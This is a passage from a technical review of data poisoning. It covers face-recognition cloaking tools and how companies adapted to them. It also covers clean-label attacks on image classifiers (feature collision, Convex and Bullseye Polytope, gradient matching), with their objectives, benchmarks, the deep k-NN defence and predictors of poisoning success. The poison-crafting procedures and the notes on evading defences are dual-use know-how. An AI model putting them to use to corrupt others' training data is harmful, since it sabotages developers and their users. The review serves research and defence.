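Real networks may cancel only part of the shift, which probably weakens decoys more than cloaks. On the line where Alice's clean photos are at 0, Bob is at 4 and her cloaked photos are at 9, the cloak still works if the new network cancels half the shift, because 4.5 is farther from 0 than Bob is. Now suppose a query for the friend is at 0, one of her clean photos is 1 unit away, and a protector whose face belongs at 10 has moved a decoy to 0.5, close enough to outrank the clean photo. If the new network cancels only a tenth of that shift, the decoy moves back to 1.45 and ranks below the clean photo. The much larger pixel changes that Evtimov and colleagues used against Azure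 might keep working longer, but they didn't test them on later networks.

### Updates, and what companies have done

Tool makers have responded with new versions. According to Softpedia's *What's new in Fawkes 1.0* (2023), version 1.0 switched to more recent face networks and began choosing among them at random for each cloak. This helped protect new photos, but not the ones that half a million downloaders might already have posted with version 0.3. When Radiya-Dixit and colleagues altered half of a person's photos with each version, the network that version 1.0 fools every time had an error rate of only 6%. The random choice of network also didn't stop the adaptive company, even though it had trained on the new version's cloaks for just 50 people.

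A later revision of *Ulixes* (2020), which presents a similar tool, accepts the criticism, citing these tests and calling for ways to hide a face that don't depend on poisoning.

Some evidence suggests that Microsoft's Azure face recognition service adapted to Fawkes, whether or not Microsoft intended it to. NDTV quoted Emily Wenger of the Fawkes team as saying that Azure "suddenly somehow became robust to cloaked images". The University of Chicago described an arms race between the two. In a student project at OS3, a Dutch master's programme, Azure's recognition figure was 96.6% for uncloaked photos and 79.3% at the strongest Fawkes setting. BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026) says that the Fawkes team saw signs in early 2021 that Azure had trained against their cloaks, and quickly updated the tool. However, outsiders could not tell such training from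 a routine upgrade to a better network.

The article adds that Fawkes was still available in early 2026 and that nobody knows whether other companies can get around it. Clearview said it could improve its network, but that is little evidence that it did. Outside researchers have also found Azure harder to check since Microsoft began requiring manual approval for its face service.

Independent tests of the older tools had mixed results. *Privacy protection based on mask template* (2022) found that Fawkes fooled Face++ and ArcFace 2.0, but against ArcFace 3.0 it either failed or badly distorted the photos. *AuraMask* (2026), which proposes decorative photo filters that also hide faces, reports that two of three networks still matched about 97% of LowKey photos, and the third matched 47%. But this test compared each altered photo with its own original, which is easier than matching it with a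 street camera image. In a second test, which used pairs of different photos, LowKey did about as well as the new filters and better than Fawkes.

### Chameleon and Protego

More recent tools compute one alteration per person instead of one per photo. *Personalized Privacy Protection Mask Against Unauthorized Facial Recognition* (Chow, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents Chameleon, which learns a mask from a set of Alice's photos and can then apply it to any new photo of her in less than a hundredth of a second. Like LowKey, it pushes her photos away from their original embeddings without choosing a target identity. When all of a person's lookup photos carried the mask, searches with clean photos failed more than 90% of the time on each of six networks that Chameleon hadn't used. The test covered ten celebrities and 123 queries.

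Chow and colleagues argue that a company can't undo a mask because removing it requires that exact mask, which nobody can reproduce without the same photos and random numbers. Their tests confirm that subtracting somebody else's mask doesn't help. But Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a network to ignore cloaks in general, without subtracting them, and a company could try the same against Chameleon, whose code is public. Chow and colleagues otherwise tested only compression and two kinds of filtering, so it remains open whether personal masks differ enough from one another to resist such training.

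A problem with the masks themselves soon appeared. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Protego*, found that Chameleon moves all of a person's photos to roughly the same place. Clean queries don't find them there, but a masked query does. Anyone who downloads Alice's masked profile picture and submits it to a face search may get the rest of her masked photos back. (Chow is an author of both papers, so this is a tool maker's finding against an earlier tool.)

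Protego therefore tries to scatter the photos as well as move them. Its objective rewards the volume that the embeddings of several masked photos span. For two embeddings of length 1, it uses 1 − cos²θ, where θ is the angle between them. This is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at a right angle. In the tests, each search returned as many photos as the person had in the lookup set. With no protection, an average of 71.7% of the results showed the right person. Masking both the query and the lookup photos without the scattering term raised this to 78.5%, making the person easier to find. With the term, it fell to 18.1%. On two networks outside the collection from which Wang and colleagues chose their stand-ins, it fell from 98% to 34% and from 82% to 20%.

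Wang and colleagues concede that a company could weaken Protego by training on masked photos, but they consider this impractical because somebody would have to label the photos by hand. Like Zhao's objection, this one fails because the company can mask photos from a public collection that already has names. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) reports that a newer tool gives around 86% protection for the top result, averaged over six networks. The paper tests the tool against noise, blur, compression and changes in brightness and contrast, which are again much weaker measures than training on the tool's output.

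### A searcher who keeps what he finds

A company may not even need a new network. In *DivTrackee versus DynTracker*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) let the searcher add every photo he recognises to the lookup set and then search again. They started with one cloaked photo of a FaceScrub celebrity and many clean photos to identify. On the first pass, LowKey held recognition to 9.4% and Fawkes to about 39%. By the end, the searcher had recognised almost 99% of the photos against either tool.

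If a camera has taken 100 pictures of Alice and nine of them match her cloaked photo, the searcher has nine clean photos under her name and can use them to find most of the others. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had found that a single clean photo in the lookup set was enough to break the protection. A wrong match could lead the searcher to collect photos of a stranger, but Fan and colleagues report that this rarely happened with a well-trained network. Operators who add identified query photos to their lookup sets, as Wenger and colleagues describe, already do something similar.

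Fan and colleagues also tested tools that alter the photos Alice posts, when the searcher has a clean picture of her and looks for more. The choice of target identity did matter here. Tools that add artificial make-up usually steer every photo toward the same other person, so a searcher who recognises one photo can use it to find the rest. When Fan and colleagues picked a different person for each photo, the repeated search recognised 79.7% of the photos altered with one such tool, down from 98.1%. Their own tool, DivTrackee, also pushes each new photo away from the last ten it altered, and reduced the figure to about 32% on the same network. The figure was still around 50% on a set of high-resolution portraits.

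A shared target identity can help against a classifier but is a weakness against this searcher, and Alice has to choose before she knows which she faces. DivTrackee also did worse against the commercial service Face++ than against public networks. Fan and colleagues suspect that Face++ had trained its network to resist altered photos, but they could not check.

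## Clean-label attacks: hitting, surrounding or centring on a victim input

Alice and the friend wanted to hide a face from every future query, but other poisoners want to change a single prediction. Suppose an attacker wants a developer's classifier to label one particular picture of a frog (the victim input) as a ship (the wrong class). She can use clean-label poisoning and slip a few slightly altered ship pictures into the training data. If the developer keeps the embedding network fixed and trains only a last layer, the attack's success depends largely on where the poisoned ships lie relative to the frog in embedding space.

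### On top of the victim

The attack in *Poison Frogs*, known as feature collision, moves a poison as close to the victim's embedding as it can. Let v be that embedding, which serves as the target vector, and let x be an ordinary picture from the wrong class. Shafahi and colleagues look for the picture p that solves

minimise ‖f(p) − v‖² + β‖p − x‖²

The first term pulls the poison toward the victim in embedding space. The second keeps its pixels close to the original image, x, so that a person still sees the class of x, which is the wrong class for the victim. β sets their balance. The algorithm takes a gradient step to reduce the first term, then moves every pixel part of the way back toward x, and repeats. With a step size of 1 and β = 0.25, each pixel moves back a fifth of the way.

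The boundary turns because each training step on the poison adds a small multiple of the poison's embedding to the last layer's weights, which raises the poison's score for the class that is wrong for the victim. The victim's score for that class rises by nearly the same amount, because its embedding is nearly the same vector.

How close the poison has to be to the victim depends on how far the boundary moves past the poison. If the poison ends up 2 units inside the region of the wrong class and the victim is 1.5 units from the poison, the victim must be inside that region too. If the victim is 3 units away, it could be on either side of the boundary.

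Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a classifier trained to tell dogs from fish, using 900 pictures of each. They attacked 1,099 test pictures one at a time, with one poisoned picture for each, and every attack succeeded. The classifier gave the wrong label with a median confidence of 99.6%, while its accuracy on other pictures fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points. The decision boundary rotated by an average of 23 degrees, mostly during the first pass through the data.

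The perfect score is partly due to the set-up. The last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could fit any labels, including the poison's. Shafahi and colleagues say that an attacker can't generally expect 100%. The attacker also needs the developer's embedding network.

### Around the victim

An attacker who doesn't have the developer's network can compute collisions on many stand-in networks at once and hope that they transfer. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, found that these collisions often fail on a new network. They also found that parts of the victim start to appear in the poison image, because each poison has to match the victim in hundreds or thousands of coordinates on every stand-in. When they tried to make a classifier mistake a fish for a hook, a fish's tail appeared on one of the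 hooks.

Zhu and colleagues' alternative, Convex Polytope, lets the poisons stay further from the victim as long as they surround it. A linear classifier's score for a weighted average of points is the same weighted average of their scores, so if every poison has a positive score, any weighted average of the poisons does too. These averages form the poisons' convex hull, which is a line segment for two poisons, a triangle for three, and a polytope in general. Zhu and colleagues prove that every linear classifier that assigns all the poisons to the attacker's intended class also assigns a victim inside the hull to that class. They also prove the converse. If the victim is outside the hull, some linear boundary separates it from all the poisons, so the attack may fail.

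With n poisons pⱼ made from originals xⱼ, and with vᵢ as the victim's embedding on stand-in network fᵢ, the software solves

minimise the sum over i of ‖vᵢ − Σⱼ cᵢⱼ fᵢ(pⱼ)‖² / ‖vᵢ‖², subject to ‖pⱼ − xⱼ‖∞ ≤ ε

The weights cᵢⱼ can't be negative and must add up to 1 for each network. Dividing by ‖vᵢ‖² prevents a network with long vectors from dominating the sum. The software finds the best weights for the current pictures, takes one gradient step on the pixels, then recomputes the weights.

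Zhu and colleagues put five poisoned ship images in a training set of 500 pictures and attacked 50 frog images, one at a time. They computed the poisons on 18 stand-in networks and tested them on eight networks with different weights, two of which also had architectures that the stand-ins didn't include. Feature collision succeeded on at most half of the frogs on every network, while Convex Polytope succeeded on about half or more on most networks. The limit on changes to the poison images was loose, though, because ε = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 lets a pixel change by 25 of 255 brightness levels.

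### In the centre

The Convex Polytope objective is zero wherever the victim lies in the poisons' convex hull. For example, poisons at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) form a right-angled triangle, and a victim at (2, 0) lies halfway along its bottom edge. With weights of ½, ½ and 0, the average of the poisons is (2, 0), so the objective is already zero and the software does not move the poisons any further. But if the developer's network places the victim slightly lower relative to the poisons, the victim falls outside the triangle and the guarantee no longer applies.

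A victim at the poisons' mean, (1.33, 1.33), also gives an objective of zero, but is safer for the attacker. The nearest edge, the sloping one, is 0.94 away, so the victim can shift by up to that distance in any direction and stay inside.

Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, therefore fix all the weights at 1/n:

minimise the sum over i of ‖vᵢ − (1/n) Σⱼ fᵢ(pⱼ)‖² / ‖vᵢ‖², subject to ‖pⱼ − xⱼ‖∞ ≤ ε

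Now the victim at (2, 0) has an error of about 2.2 before the division by ‖vᵢ‖², and only the mean has an error of zero. The mean is close to the best position in this triangle and much easier to compute. The best position is (1.17, 1.17), the point farthest from all three edges, where the victim could shift by 1.17 in any direction without leaving the triangle.

The formula also shows how centring differs from collision. The average squared distance from the poisons to the victim equals the squared distance from their mean to the victim plus the poisons' own spread around that mean. Feature collision tries to reduce both parts, whereas Bullseye Polytope ignores the spread. With the victim at the triangle's mean, feature collision would still count an average squared distance of 7.1 as error. (Zhu and colleagues call feature collision a special case of their method with equal weights, but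 equal weights actually give the Bullseye objective.)

Aghakhani and colleagues tested whether the benefit came from centring or just from fixing the weights. Of the nine other sets of fixed weights they tried, the more even ones generally did better, especially on networks with an unfamiliar architecture. The weights that Convex Polytope finds are rather uneven, about as concentrated as if three of the five poisons carried nearly all the weight.

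The triangle explains this only in part, because a triangle has the same number of dimensions as the plane it lies in. Five poisons span at most four dimensions, but the embedding space has hundreds, so almost any shift would move the victim out of their polytope, even from the centre. The attack can still work because a classifier that classifies the poisons correctly usually leaves some margin around them.

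Even weights have another advantage, in any number of dimensions, because errors in the positions of equally weighted poisons partly cancel out. An attack that relies on one or two poisons fails if the new network misplaces them. Suppose the new network displaces each poison by an independent random error with a mean squared length of s². The weighted average of the poisons then has a mean squared error of s² times the sum of the squared weights, which is 0.5 s² for the victim on the triangle's edge, 0.33 s² for the one at the mean, and 0.2 s² with five equally weighted poisons.

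With the embedding network fixed and five poisons, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 42.5% of attacks and Convex Polytope in 37.25%. With ten poisons, the rates were 57.75% and 51.25%. These gains are modest, but Bullseye Polytope took seven minutes to compute the ten poisons, compared with about ten hours for Convex Polytope, because it didn't have to search for weights. When the attacker's stand-in networks shared no training pictures with the developer's network, centring hardly helped, and both attacks succeeded only 20 to 25% of the time.

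Allowing larger pixel changes also helped little beyond ε = 0.05. Raising ε from 0.01 to 0.05 increased Bullseye's success from 4.5% to about 40%, but raising it to 0.3 brought success to only 43%. Aghakhani and colleagues found that attacks mostly failed because clean frog images in the training set lay very close to the victim and kept it in its own class. Extra poisons helped because they could outnumber those images, much as FoggySight's decoys have to outnumber clean photos.

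An attacker may also want to target an object from many angles rather than in a single picture. Aghakhani and colleagues did this for cars by replacing v with the mean embedding of several views, as FoggySight's mean rule does for a face. Using five views instead of one raised the success rate on unseen angles by more than 16 percentage points, to almost 50%, without adding poisons.

### When the embeddings move

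All three attacks place poisons at chosen positions in an embedding space and rely on the developer keeping that space fixed. If the developer retrains every layer, the network can fit a poison by moving the poison's embedding instead of the boundary.

Shafahi and colleagues observed this when they used one poisoned frog image to attack a picture of an aeroplane. The two embeddings overlapped before retraining. Afterwards, the frog was back among the other frogs, the aeroplane was still among the aeroplanes, and the boundary had barely moved. The poison had exploited flaws in the network's early layers, and retraining with the correct label repaired them. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026), a study of mislabelled backdoor images, describes a similar effect in which training pulls every example with a given label toward the mean embedding of that class. This pull acts on a clean-label poison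 but not on the victim, which has no label in the training set.

To keep the victim's embedding close to those of the poisons during retraining, Shafahi and colleagues blended a copy of the victim into each poison at 30% opacity, and used 50 poisons made from different pictures. About 60% of these attacks succeeded when the victim was a bird and the wrong class was "dog". Retraining moved the victim's embedding to the wrong class along with the poisons, while the boundary still turned by only a fraction of a degree.

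Zhu and colleagues handled retraining by surrounding the victim in several layers of the network at once. Poisons that surrounded it only in the last embedding almost never worked, while the multi-layer version succeeded more than 60% of the time on architectures included among the stand-ins. In the same kind of test, Bullseye Polytope improved on Convex Polytope by about 18 points on average, and by almost 27 when it also averaged over random variations of each stand-in. The gain was larger than on fixed networks, which fits the idea that centring matters more when the embeddings shift more.

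In these experiments, the developer adjusted a trained network, so the embeddings kept some of their original arrangement. A developer who trains from scratch starts with random weights, so no embedding space exists yet when the attacker makes her poisons. The one that training produces may place the victim and the poisons quite differently than her stand-in does.

### A direction instead of a point

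In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) have the attacker target a gradient instead. If she could add the frog picture to the training set with the label "ship", the network would learn the mistake directly. She can't, but she can work out how that example would change the network. The example's gradient with respect to the network's weights is a vector with one number per weight, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. The attacker alters her ship pictures so that their gradients add up to a vector in the same direction as the frog example's gradient. Geiping and colleagues call this gradient matching.

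Let g be the gradient of the loss on the victim with the wrong label, and let gⱼ be the gradient of the loss on poison j with its ordinary label. The software solves

minimise 1 − cos(g, Σⱼ gⱼ), subject to ‖pⱼ − xⱼ‖∞ ≤ ε

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. Only the sum of the poisons' gradients has to match the victim's gradient. In a network with two weights, poisons with gradients (1, 2) and (3, −1) add up to (4, 1), which points the same way as a victim's gradient of (8, 2), although neither poison's gradient does so alone.

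For a fixed network, gradient matching is close to Bullseye Polytope. In the last layer of a two-class classifier, a poison's gradient is its embedding times −(1 − q), where q is the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong class. If q is about equal for all the poisons, matching the victim's gradient means pointing their mean embedding in the same direction as the victim's. Gradient matching also covers the weights of every other layer, which change too when the developer trains from scratch.

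The attacker starts from a trained stand-in model, keeps its weights fixed and picks a set of pictures from the wrong class. She adds random noise to them within the bound, then takes 250 steps to improve the match. At each step she randomly shifts and flips the poisons, because the developer will probably do the same during training. She runs the procedure eight times, starting from different noise each time, and keeps the best set.

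The gradients have to stay matched as the developer's weights change. After a small training step of size α, the loss on the victim with the wrong label falls by about α · ‖G‖ · ‖g‖ · cos θ, where G is the gradient on the training data and θ is the angle between G and g. As long as the cosine stays positive and the steps are small enough, ordinary training makes the network more likely to misclassify the victim. Geiping and colleagues prove a version of this, but they can't guarantee that the cosine stays positive, because the attacker optimises it for only one set of weights. When they measured it, the cosine was positive on average throughout training with poisoned data and negative with clean data.

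They also ran feature collision and Bullseye Polytope within the same procedure, changing only the objective. The developer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images in ten classes, with 1% of the training data poisoned.

| Objective | 6-layer network, ε = 32 | ResNet-18 (18 layers), ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 52.5% | 1.25% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 78.75% | 3.75% |
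| Gradient matching | 86.25% | 90% |

Here ε is on the scale of 0 to 255. Each figure comes from ten victims and eight newly trained networks per victim, so the gap between the last two rows on the small network could be chance. The gap on ResNet-18 is too large to be chance. Attacks that aim at a point in embedding space can still work when a shallow network is trained from scratch, but they almost never worked on the deeper one.

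The attack also works on ImageNet, which has more than a million training pictures. A ResNet-18 misclassified the victim 80% of the time when the attacker altered only one picture in 2,000, with ε = 8. The researchers also tested the attack on Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose internals they couldn't see. Even at ε = 32, the wrong class came first in only one of five runs, though it was among the top five answers in all of them.

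### The attacks under equal conditions

The success rates in the original papers aren't comparable, because each paper used its own networks, bounds and training methods. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the original experiments, then changed one thing at a time. In their original settings, feature collision succeeded 92% of the time and Convex Polytope 88%. When the developer used the more common training method and randomly cropped and flipped the pictures, these rates dropped to 51% and 19%. Flipping the victim picture horizontally was alone enough to cut feature collision's success rate to 7%.

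They then set up a common test with ε = 8. They chose pairs of victim and wrong class at random, since success varies a good deal from pair to pair. The attacker had only one stand-in network. In the tests with a fixed embedding network, the developer trained the last layer on pictures that the network hadn't seen before. The table gives success rates in percent for CIFAR-10 and for TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

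| Attack | CIFAR-10: fixed, attacker's network | CIFAR-10: fixed, other networks | CIFAR-10: from scratch | TinyImageNet: fixed, attacker's network | TinyImageNet: fixed, other networks | TinyImageNet: from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.3 | 49 | 2 | 4 |
| Convex Polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.7 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 100 | 10.5 | 44 |
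| Gradient matching | – | – | 26 | – | – | 32 |

Centring was by far the best choice when the attacker had the developer's network. Its protection against shifts is useful even then, because the developer's random crops and flips change the poisons' embeddings during training.

On other networks, none of the attacks worked well. Centring beat the alternatives by only 1.5 points on CIFAR-10, and surrounding the victim was no better than colliding with it. The earlier papers reported much higher rates with 18 stand-in networks and a bound three times as large. Choosing a better position for the poisons apparently doesn't help much if the attacker knows that position on only one network.

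Schwarzschild and colleagues ran only 25 trials of the test in the last column, so Bullseye Polytope's 44% represents 11 successes, against 8 for gradient matching. Aghakhani and colleagues present this as a victory for embedding space, but the evidence is weak. The result does show that poisons aimed at a point sometimes survive training from scratch. They did much better here than on CIFAR-10, possibly because the test used a different architecture, VGG16.

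The benchmark also casts doubt on the poison share as a measure of the attacker's effort. When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept this share at 1% and varied the size of the training set, success rates changed without a consistent trend. One poison in 100 pictures and 500 in 50,000 therefore aren't equally strong attacks, even though the share is the same.

### Checking a poison's neighbours

A poison that collides with a frog's embedding, or helps to surround it, is a picture labelled "ship" in the middle of a cluster of frogs. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, use this to remove it before training. For every training picture, the defence finds the k nearest others in embedding space and counts their labels. If the picture's own label isn't the most common one among them, the developer discards the picture. (This k is the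 number of neighbours that vote, not the number of search results.)

With five poisons and k = 11, at most four of a poison's neighbours can be other poisons. The remaining seven are probably frogs, and they outvote the ships. Peri and colleagues therefore recommend a k of more than twice the number of poisons. The developer doesn't know that number but can choose a large k to be safe. Peri and colleagues suggest a k of one to two times the number of pictures in a class, because a much larger k would also remove many clean pictures.

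The defence found 799 of 800 feature collision poisons and discarded 0.6% of the clean pictures. It found all 510 Convex Polytope poisons but discarded 4.3% of the clean pictures. A simpler filter, which removes the pictures farthest from the mean of their class, found almost all of the Convex Polytope poisons but only about half of the feature collision poisons.

Aghakhani and colleagues later tested the defence against both polytope attacks. The table shows how often the attacks still succeeded.

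| k | Convex, 5 poisons | Bullseye, 5 poisons | Convex, 10 poisons | Bullseye, 10 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 37.25% | 42.5% | 51.25% | 57.75% |
| 1 | 6.75% | 20.5% | 14% | 49.25% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 0% | 2.25% | 26.5% |
| 22 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.25% |

Bullseye Polytope withstands the defence better than the other attack when k is small, but both fail once k is more than twice the number of poisons. The attacker can get around this if she has more poisons than the victim's true class has pictures, because that class is then too small to win the vote. Peri and colleagues solve part of this problem by copying the pictures in small classes until all classes are the same size. The defence is also weaker if the victim belongs to none of the classes. When Aghakhani and colleagues used flowers as victims for a classifier with no flower class, 66% of attacks still succeeded at k =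 50.

Gradient matching leaves no such cluster for the defence to find. Its poisons don't need to be near the victim, and Geiping and colleagues found that the poisons' embeddings were distributed like those of clean pictures, so filters did little better than guessing. Training with differential privacy, which limits the influence of each example and adds noise to the gradients, reduced the attack's success, but pushing it below 15% lowered accuracy by more than 20 points. Even against the older attacks, the neighbour vote requires an embedding network that the poisons haven't influenced. Developers who adapt a trusted network have one, but those who train from scratch on scraped pictures may not.

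### Work from 2025 and 2026

The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) presents the three embedding-space attacks as a series of improvements, each fixing a weakness in the one before. The benchmark supports this only for Bullseye Polytope. Convex Polytope did worse than feature collision on TinyImageNet, even on the attacker's own network.

Researchers still test newer defences against the old attacks. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes to clean training data by comparing it with verified examples, follows the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues and tests against feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching. It adds perturbation bounds of 16 and 22 to the original 8, which lets the attacker make larger changes. But each setting has only 20 trials, so one success changes the success rate by five percentage points.

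*DRL-CLBA* (2026) applies feature collision to sound. The attacker adds a trigger to recordings from one class and uses their embeddings as target vectors for correctly labelled recordings from another. A speech classifier that trains on the poisons learns to associate the trigger's position in embedding space with the wrong class. This is a backdoor attack, so it can affect any recording that carries the trigger. The benchmark included an earlier version for images, from 2019, which succeeded in 10% of trials on CIFAR-10 when the attacker had the developer's embedding network.

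## Which inputs and which wrong classes are easiest to poison

An attack's published success rate is usually an average over many victim inputs, and few of those inputs may have a rate close to it. Xu and colleagues ran gradient matching against the first 100 planes in CIFAR-10's test set. They attacked each plane once for each of the nine wrong classes, with a poison share of 1%, and trained eight new networks on each poisoned data set. The average success rate was 78.94%. But the attack worked on all eight networks in 58.67% of the 900 cases, and it worked less than 40% of the time in 17.44% of them.

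Eight runs give only a rough estimate of a single case's success rate. An attack that works 90% of the time has a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row, so some of the perfect scores are probably luck. But luck can't explain the cases that mostly failed, because if every case had a true rate of 79%, only about 1% of them would have succeeded in three or fewer of the eight runs.

### Four measures that need no attack

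Xu and colleagues wanted to predict the easy and hard cases without running any attack. They reasoned that if a network keeps changing its mind about an image during training, the image probably lies near a decision boundary, where a small push is enough. Their main measure, ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), is the share of correct predictions over M training runs of N epochs each, an epoch being one pass through the training data:

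EPA = (number of correct predictions for the image) / (M · N)

On CIFAR-10 they used 100 runs of 40 epochs, so each image's EPA summarises 4,000 predictions.

A defender often doesn't know an input's true label, so the dominant prediction score (DPS) measures how often the networks make their most frequent prediction, whether or not it is correct. If they call a car a truck 3,600 times and a car 400 times, its EPA is 0.1 but its DPS is 0.9. Such cases are rare among the images with the highest scores. In the top 20% by DPS, the most frequent prediction was correct for 99.55% of images, compared with 80.24% over the whole test set. DPS is therefore good at finding images with a high EPA, but it misses some with a low EPA.

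The other two measures depend on the wrong class. Let w be the weights of a clean network and g the gradient of its loss on the victim input with the wrong label. The poisoning distance is

δ = the smallest η > 0 for which a network with weights w − η·g predicts the wrong class

A computer can find δ by doubling η until the prediction changes and then narrowing the interval. Despite its name, δ is a step size. The weights move by δ·‖g‖, so two inputs with the same δ may require weight changes of different lengths.

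The last measure, τ, is a lower bound on the poison share. It starts from the weights w′ that this single step produces. The clean training data pull the weights away from w′, and the poisons have to cancel that pull if training is to settle there. With ḡ as the average gradient of the clean data at w′, and C as a constant that depends on the number of classes,

τ = max(0, w′·ḡ / C)

This bound applies only to reaching w′. Other weights may also misclassify the input and take fewer poisons to reach, so an attack can succeed with a share below τ.

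| Measure | Needs the true label | Needs clean training data | Depends on the wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA | yes | yes | no |
| DPS | no | yes | no |
| Poisoning distance δ | no | no, only a trained network | yes |
| Lower bound τ | no | yes | yes |

### Images that networks learn consistently

For the main experiment, Xu and colleagues took the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest from each of the ten classes. They attacked each image once for every combination of nine wrong classes and eight networks, for a total of 72,000 runs. For planes, the attack succeeded in 47.28% of runs on the consistently classified images and 93.83% of runs on the inconsistent ones. Attacks succeeded more often on the inconsistent images in every class.

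Attack success rates vary within a class. Among three cars, 22% of attacks succeeded against the one with an EPA of 0.9988, 90% against the one with an EPA of 0.68, and 99% against the one with an EPA of 0.03.

Part of the difference could arise because a clean network already assigns some inconsistent images to the wrong class, so the attack counts as a success without having any effect. Xu and colleagues removed 1,135 such cases out of 9,000 before they compared wrong classes, but they don't describe doing this for the comparison by EPA. Nearly all of these cases must involve inconsistent images, and would make up about a quarter of that group. If planes are typical and all of these cases counted as successes, the success rate for the other inconsistent planes would still be about 92%.

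A second experiment avoids the problem. The embedding network was fixed, the developer trained only the last layer, and every victim was an image that all the clean networks classified correctly at the end of training. Bullseye Polytope succeeded on 94.7% of the low-EPA images and 49.8% of the high-EPA ones, while feature collision succeeded on 28.4% and 1.2%.

A defender can't replace the repeated training with a check of the finished network's confidence, because that confidence can miss differences in how easily inputs are poisoned. Xu and colleagues tested this on two groups of planes, with "bird" as the wrong class. The finished network was almost certain of the right answer for both groups, but the attack succeeded 46.8% of the time on the first and 90.5% on the second. The groups' average EPAs were 0.9955 and 0.9249. In a training run of 40 epochs, the second group's EPA corresponds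 to about three epochs with a wrong prediction, which the final confidence doesn't reflect.

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, offer a possible reason why consistency matters. They conjecture that if the best learning method needs n clean examples to classify a given input correctly, no defence can protect that input against more than about N/n poisons in a training set of N examples, up to a constant factor. With that many poisons, a random sample of n examples contains one poison on average. In a training set of 50,000, an input that takes 100 examples to learn could withstand roughly 500 poisons, and one that takes 5,000 examples roughly ten.

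Wang and colleagues prove this for a few simple problems, such as classes that form round clusters of equal width. They assume an attacker who can add and remove any examples, so the result doesn't directly cover small changes to correctly labelled images. But images that networks classify correctly from early in training are plausibly the ones that take few examples to learn.

### The choice of wrong class

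For each victim class, Xu and colleagues compared the wrong classes with the lowest and highest average success rates. If δ and τ measure difficulty, both should be smaller for the easier wrong class. The table shows five of the ten classes, with the value for the harder wrong class first.

| Victim's class | Success rate | Distance δ | Lower bound τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 0.57, 0.74 | 0.119, 0.105 | 0.24%, 0.19% |
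| Ship | 0.67, 0.93 | 0.119, 0.085 | 0.34%, 0.23% |
| Horse | 0.69, 0.87 | 0.106, 0.137 | 0.08%, 0.12% |
| Cat | 0.92, 0.99 | 0.093, 0.095 | 0.05%, 0.04% |
| Dog | 0.91, 0.98 | 0.115, 0.102 | 0.10%, 0.25% |

An attacker who wants a ship misclassified, and doesn't care as what, can raise her success rate from 67% to 93% by choosing the right class. The distance and the lower bound would usually help her choose. Each gives the right direction for eight of the ten classes, but the distance fails for horses and cats, and the lower bound fails for horses and dogs. That is better than guessing, but not by much, since coin flips would get at least eight out of ten right about 5% of the time.

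Xu and colleagues attribute the failures for cats and dogs to the small difference in success rate between their easiest and hardest wrong classes. This doesn't explain the failure for horses, where the difference is 18 points and both measures predict the reverse order.

They also compared every pair of wrong classes for each of the 1,000 images. On average, pairs with a larger difference in success also had a larger difference in δ. But an average over thousands of pairs can show a clear trend even if the measure is often wrong about individual pairs, and an attacker or defender usually cares about only one pair.

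### Where the predictions fail

The main experiment compared the two extremes of each class. When Xu and colleagues instead drew 200 planes at random, success under gradient matching had a correlation of only −0.144 with EPA and −0.095 with DPS. The EPA correlation accounts for about 2% of the variation and, with 200 images, is barely distinguishable from zero. Under Bullseye Polytope the correlations were stronger, at −0.511 for EPA and −0.390 for DPS. Xu and colleagues take the consistent negative sign as confirmation, but the gradient matching result is weak support.

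EPA may act more like a threshold than a steady influence on how hard an image is to poison. The planes with an average EPA of 0.92 were already easy to poison, as was the car at 0.68, and only images with an EPA very close to 1 were hard to poison. A correlation coefficient measures how well a straight line fits, so it would understate such a relationship. A small test on another network, VGG-13, is also consistent with this. With "bird" as the wrong class, gradient matching succeeded 21.9% of the time on high-EPA images, 78.1% on images in the middle, and 100% on low-EPA images.

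The poison share also affects how well EPA predicts success. Xu and colleagues point out that no measure can predict much when an attack almost always succeeds. With a poison share of 1%, gradient matching succeeded on 96.3% of the high-EPA dogs and 98.8% of the low-EPA ones. At 0.1%, the rates were 26.3% and 66.2%. But high success rates can't fully explain the weak correlation among planes, which were the hardest class to poison.

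The pattern did not hold on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. Gradient matching toward one wrong class succeeded 65.6% of the time on high-EPA images, 84.4% on images in the middle, and only 25% on low-EPA images, the opposite of what EPA predicts. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting. With 500 training images per class, the network doesn't learn the classes well, and its predictions fluctuate for reasons largely unrelated to the individual image. They also suspect that having more classes makes the predictions less stable.

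Another possible reason is that an attack counts as a success only if the network predicts the chosen wrong class. An image that a network confuses with five kinds of dog has a low EPA, but that doesn't make it easy to get the image misclassified as a goldfish. With 200 classes, the chosen one will seldom be among those the network already confuses with the image.

The TinyImageNet differences may also be largely due to chance. All the rates are multiples of 1/32, which suggests four images per group with eight networks each, so one or two unusual images could reverse the order. They could also reverse the result of the VGG-13 test, which favoured EPA.

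### The image or the class pair

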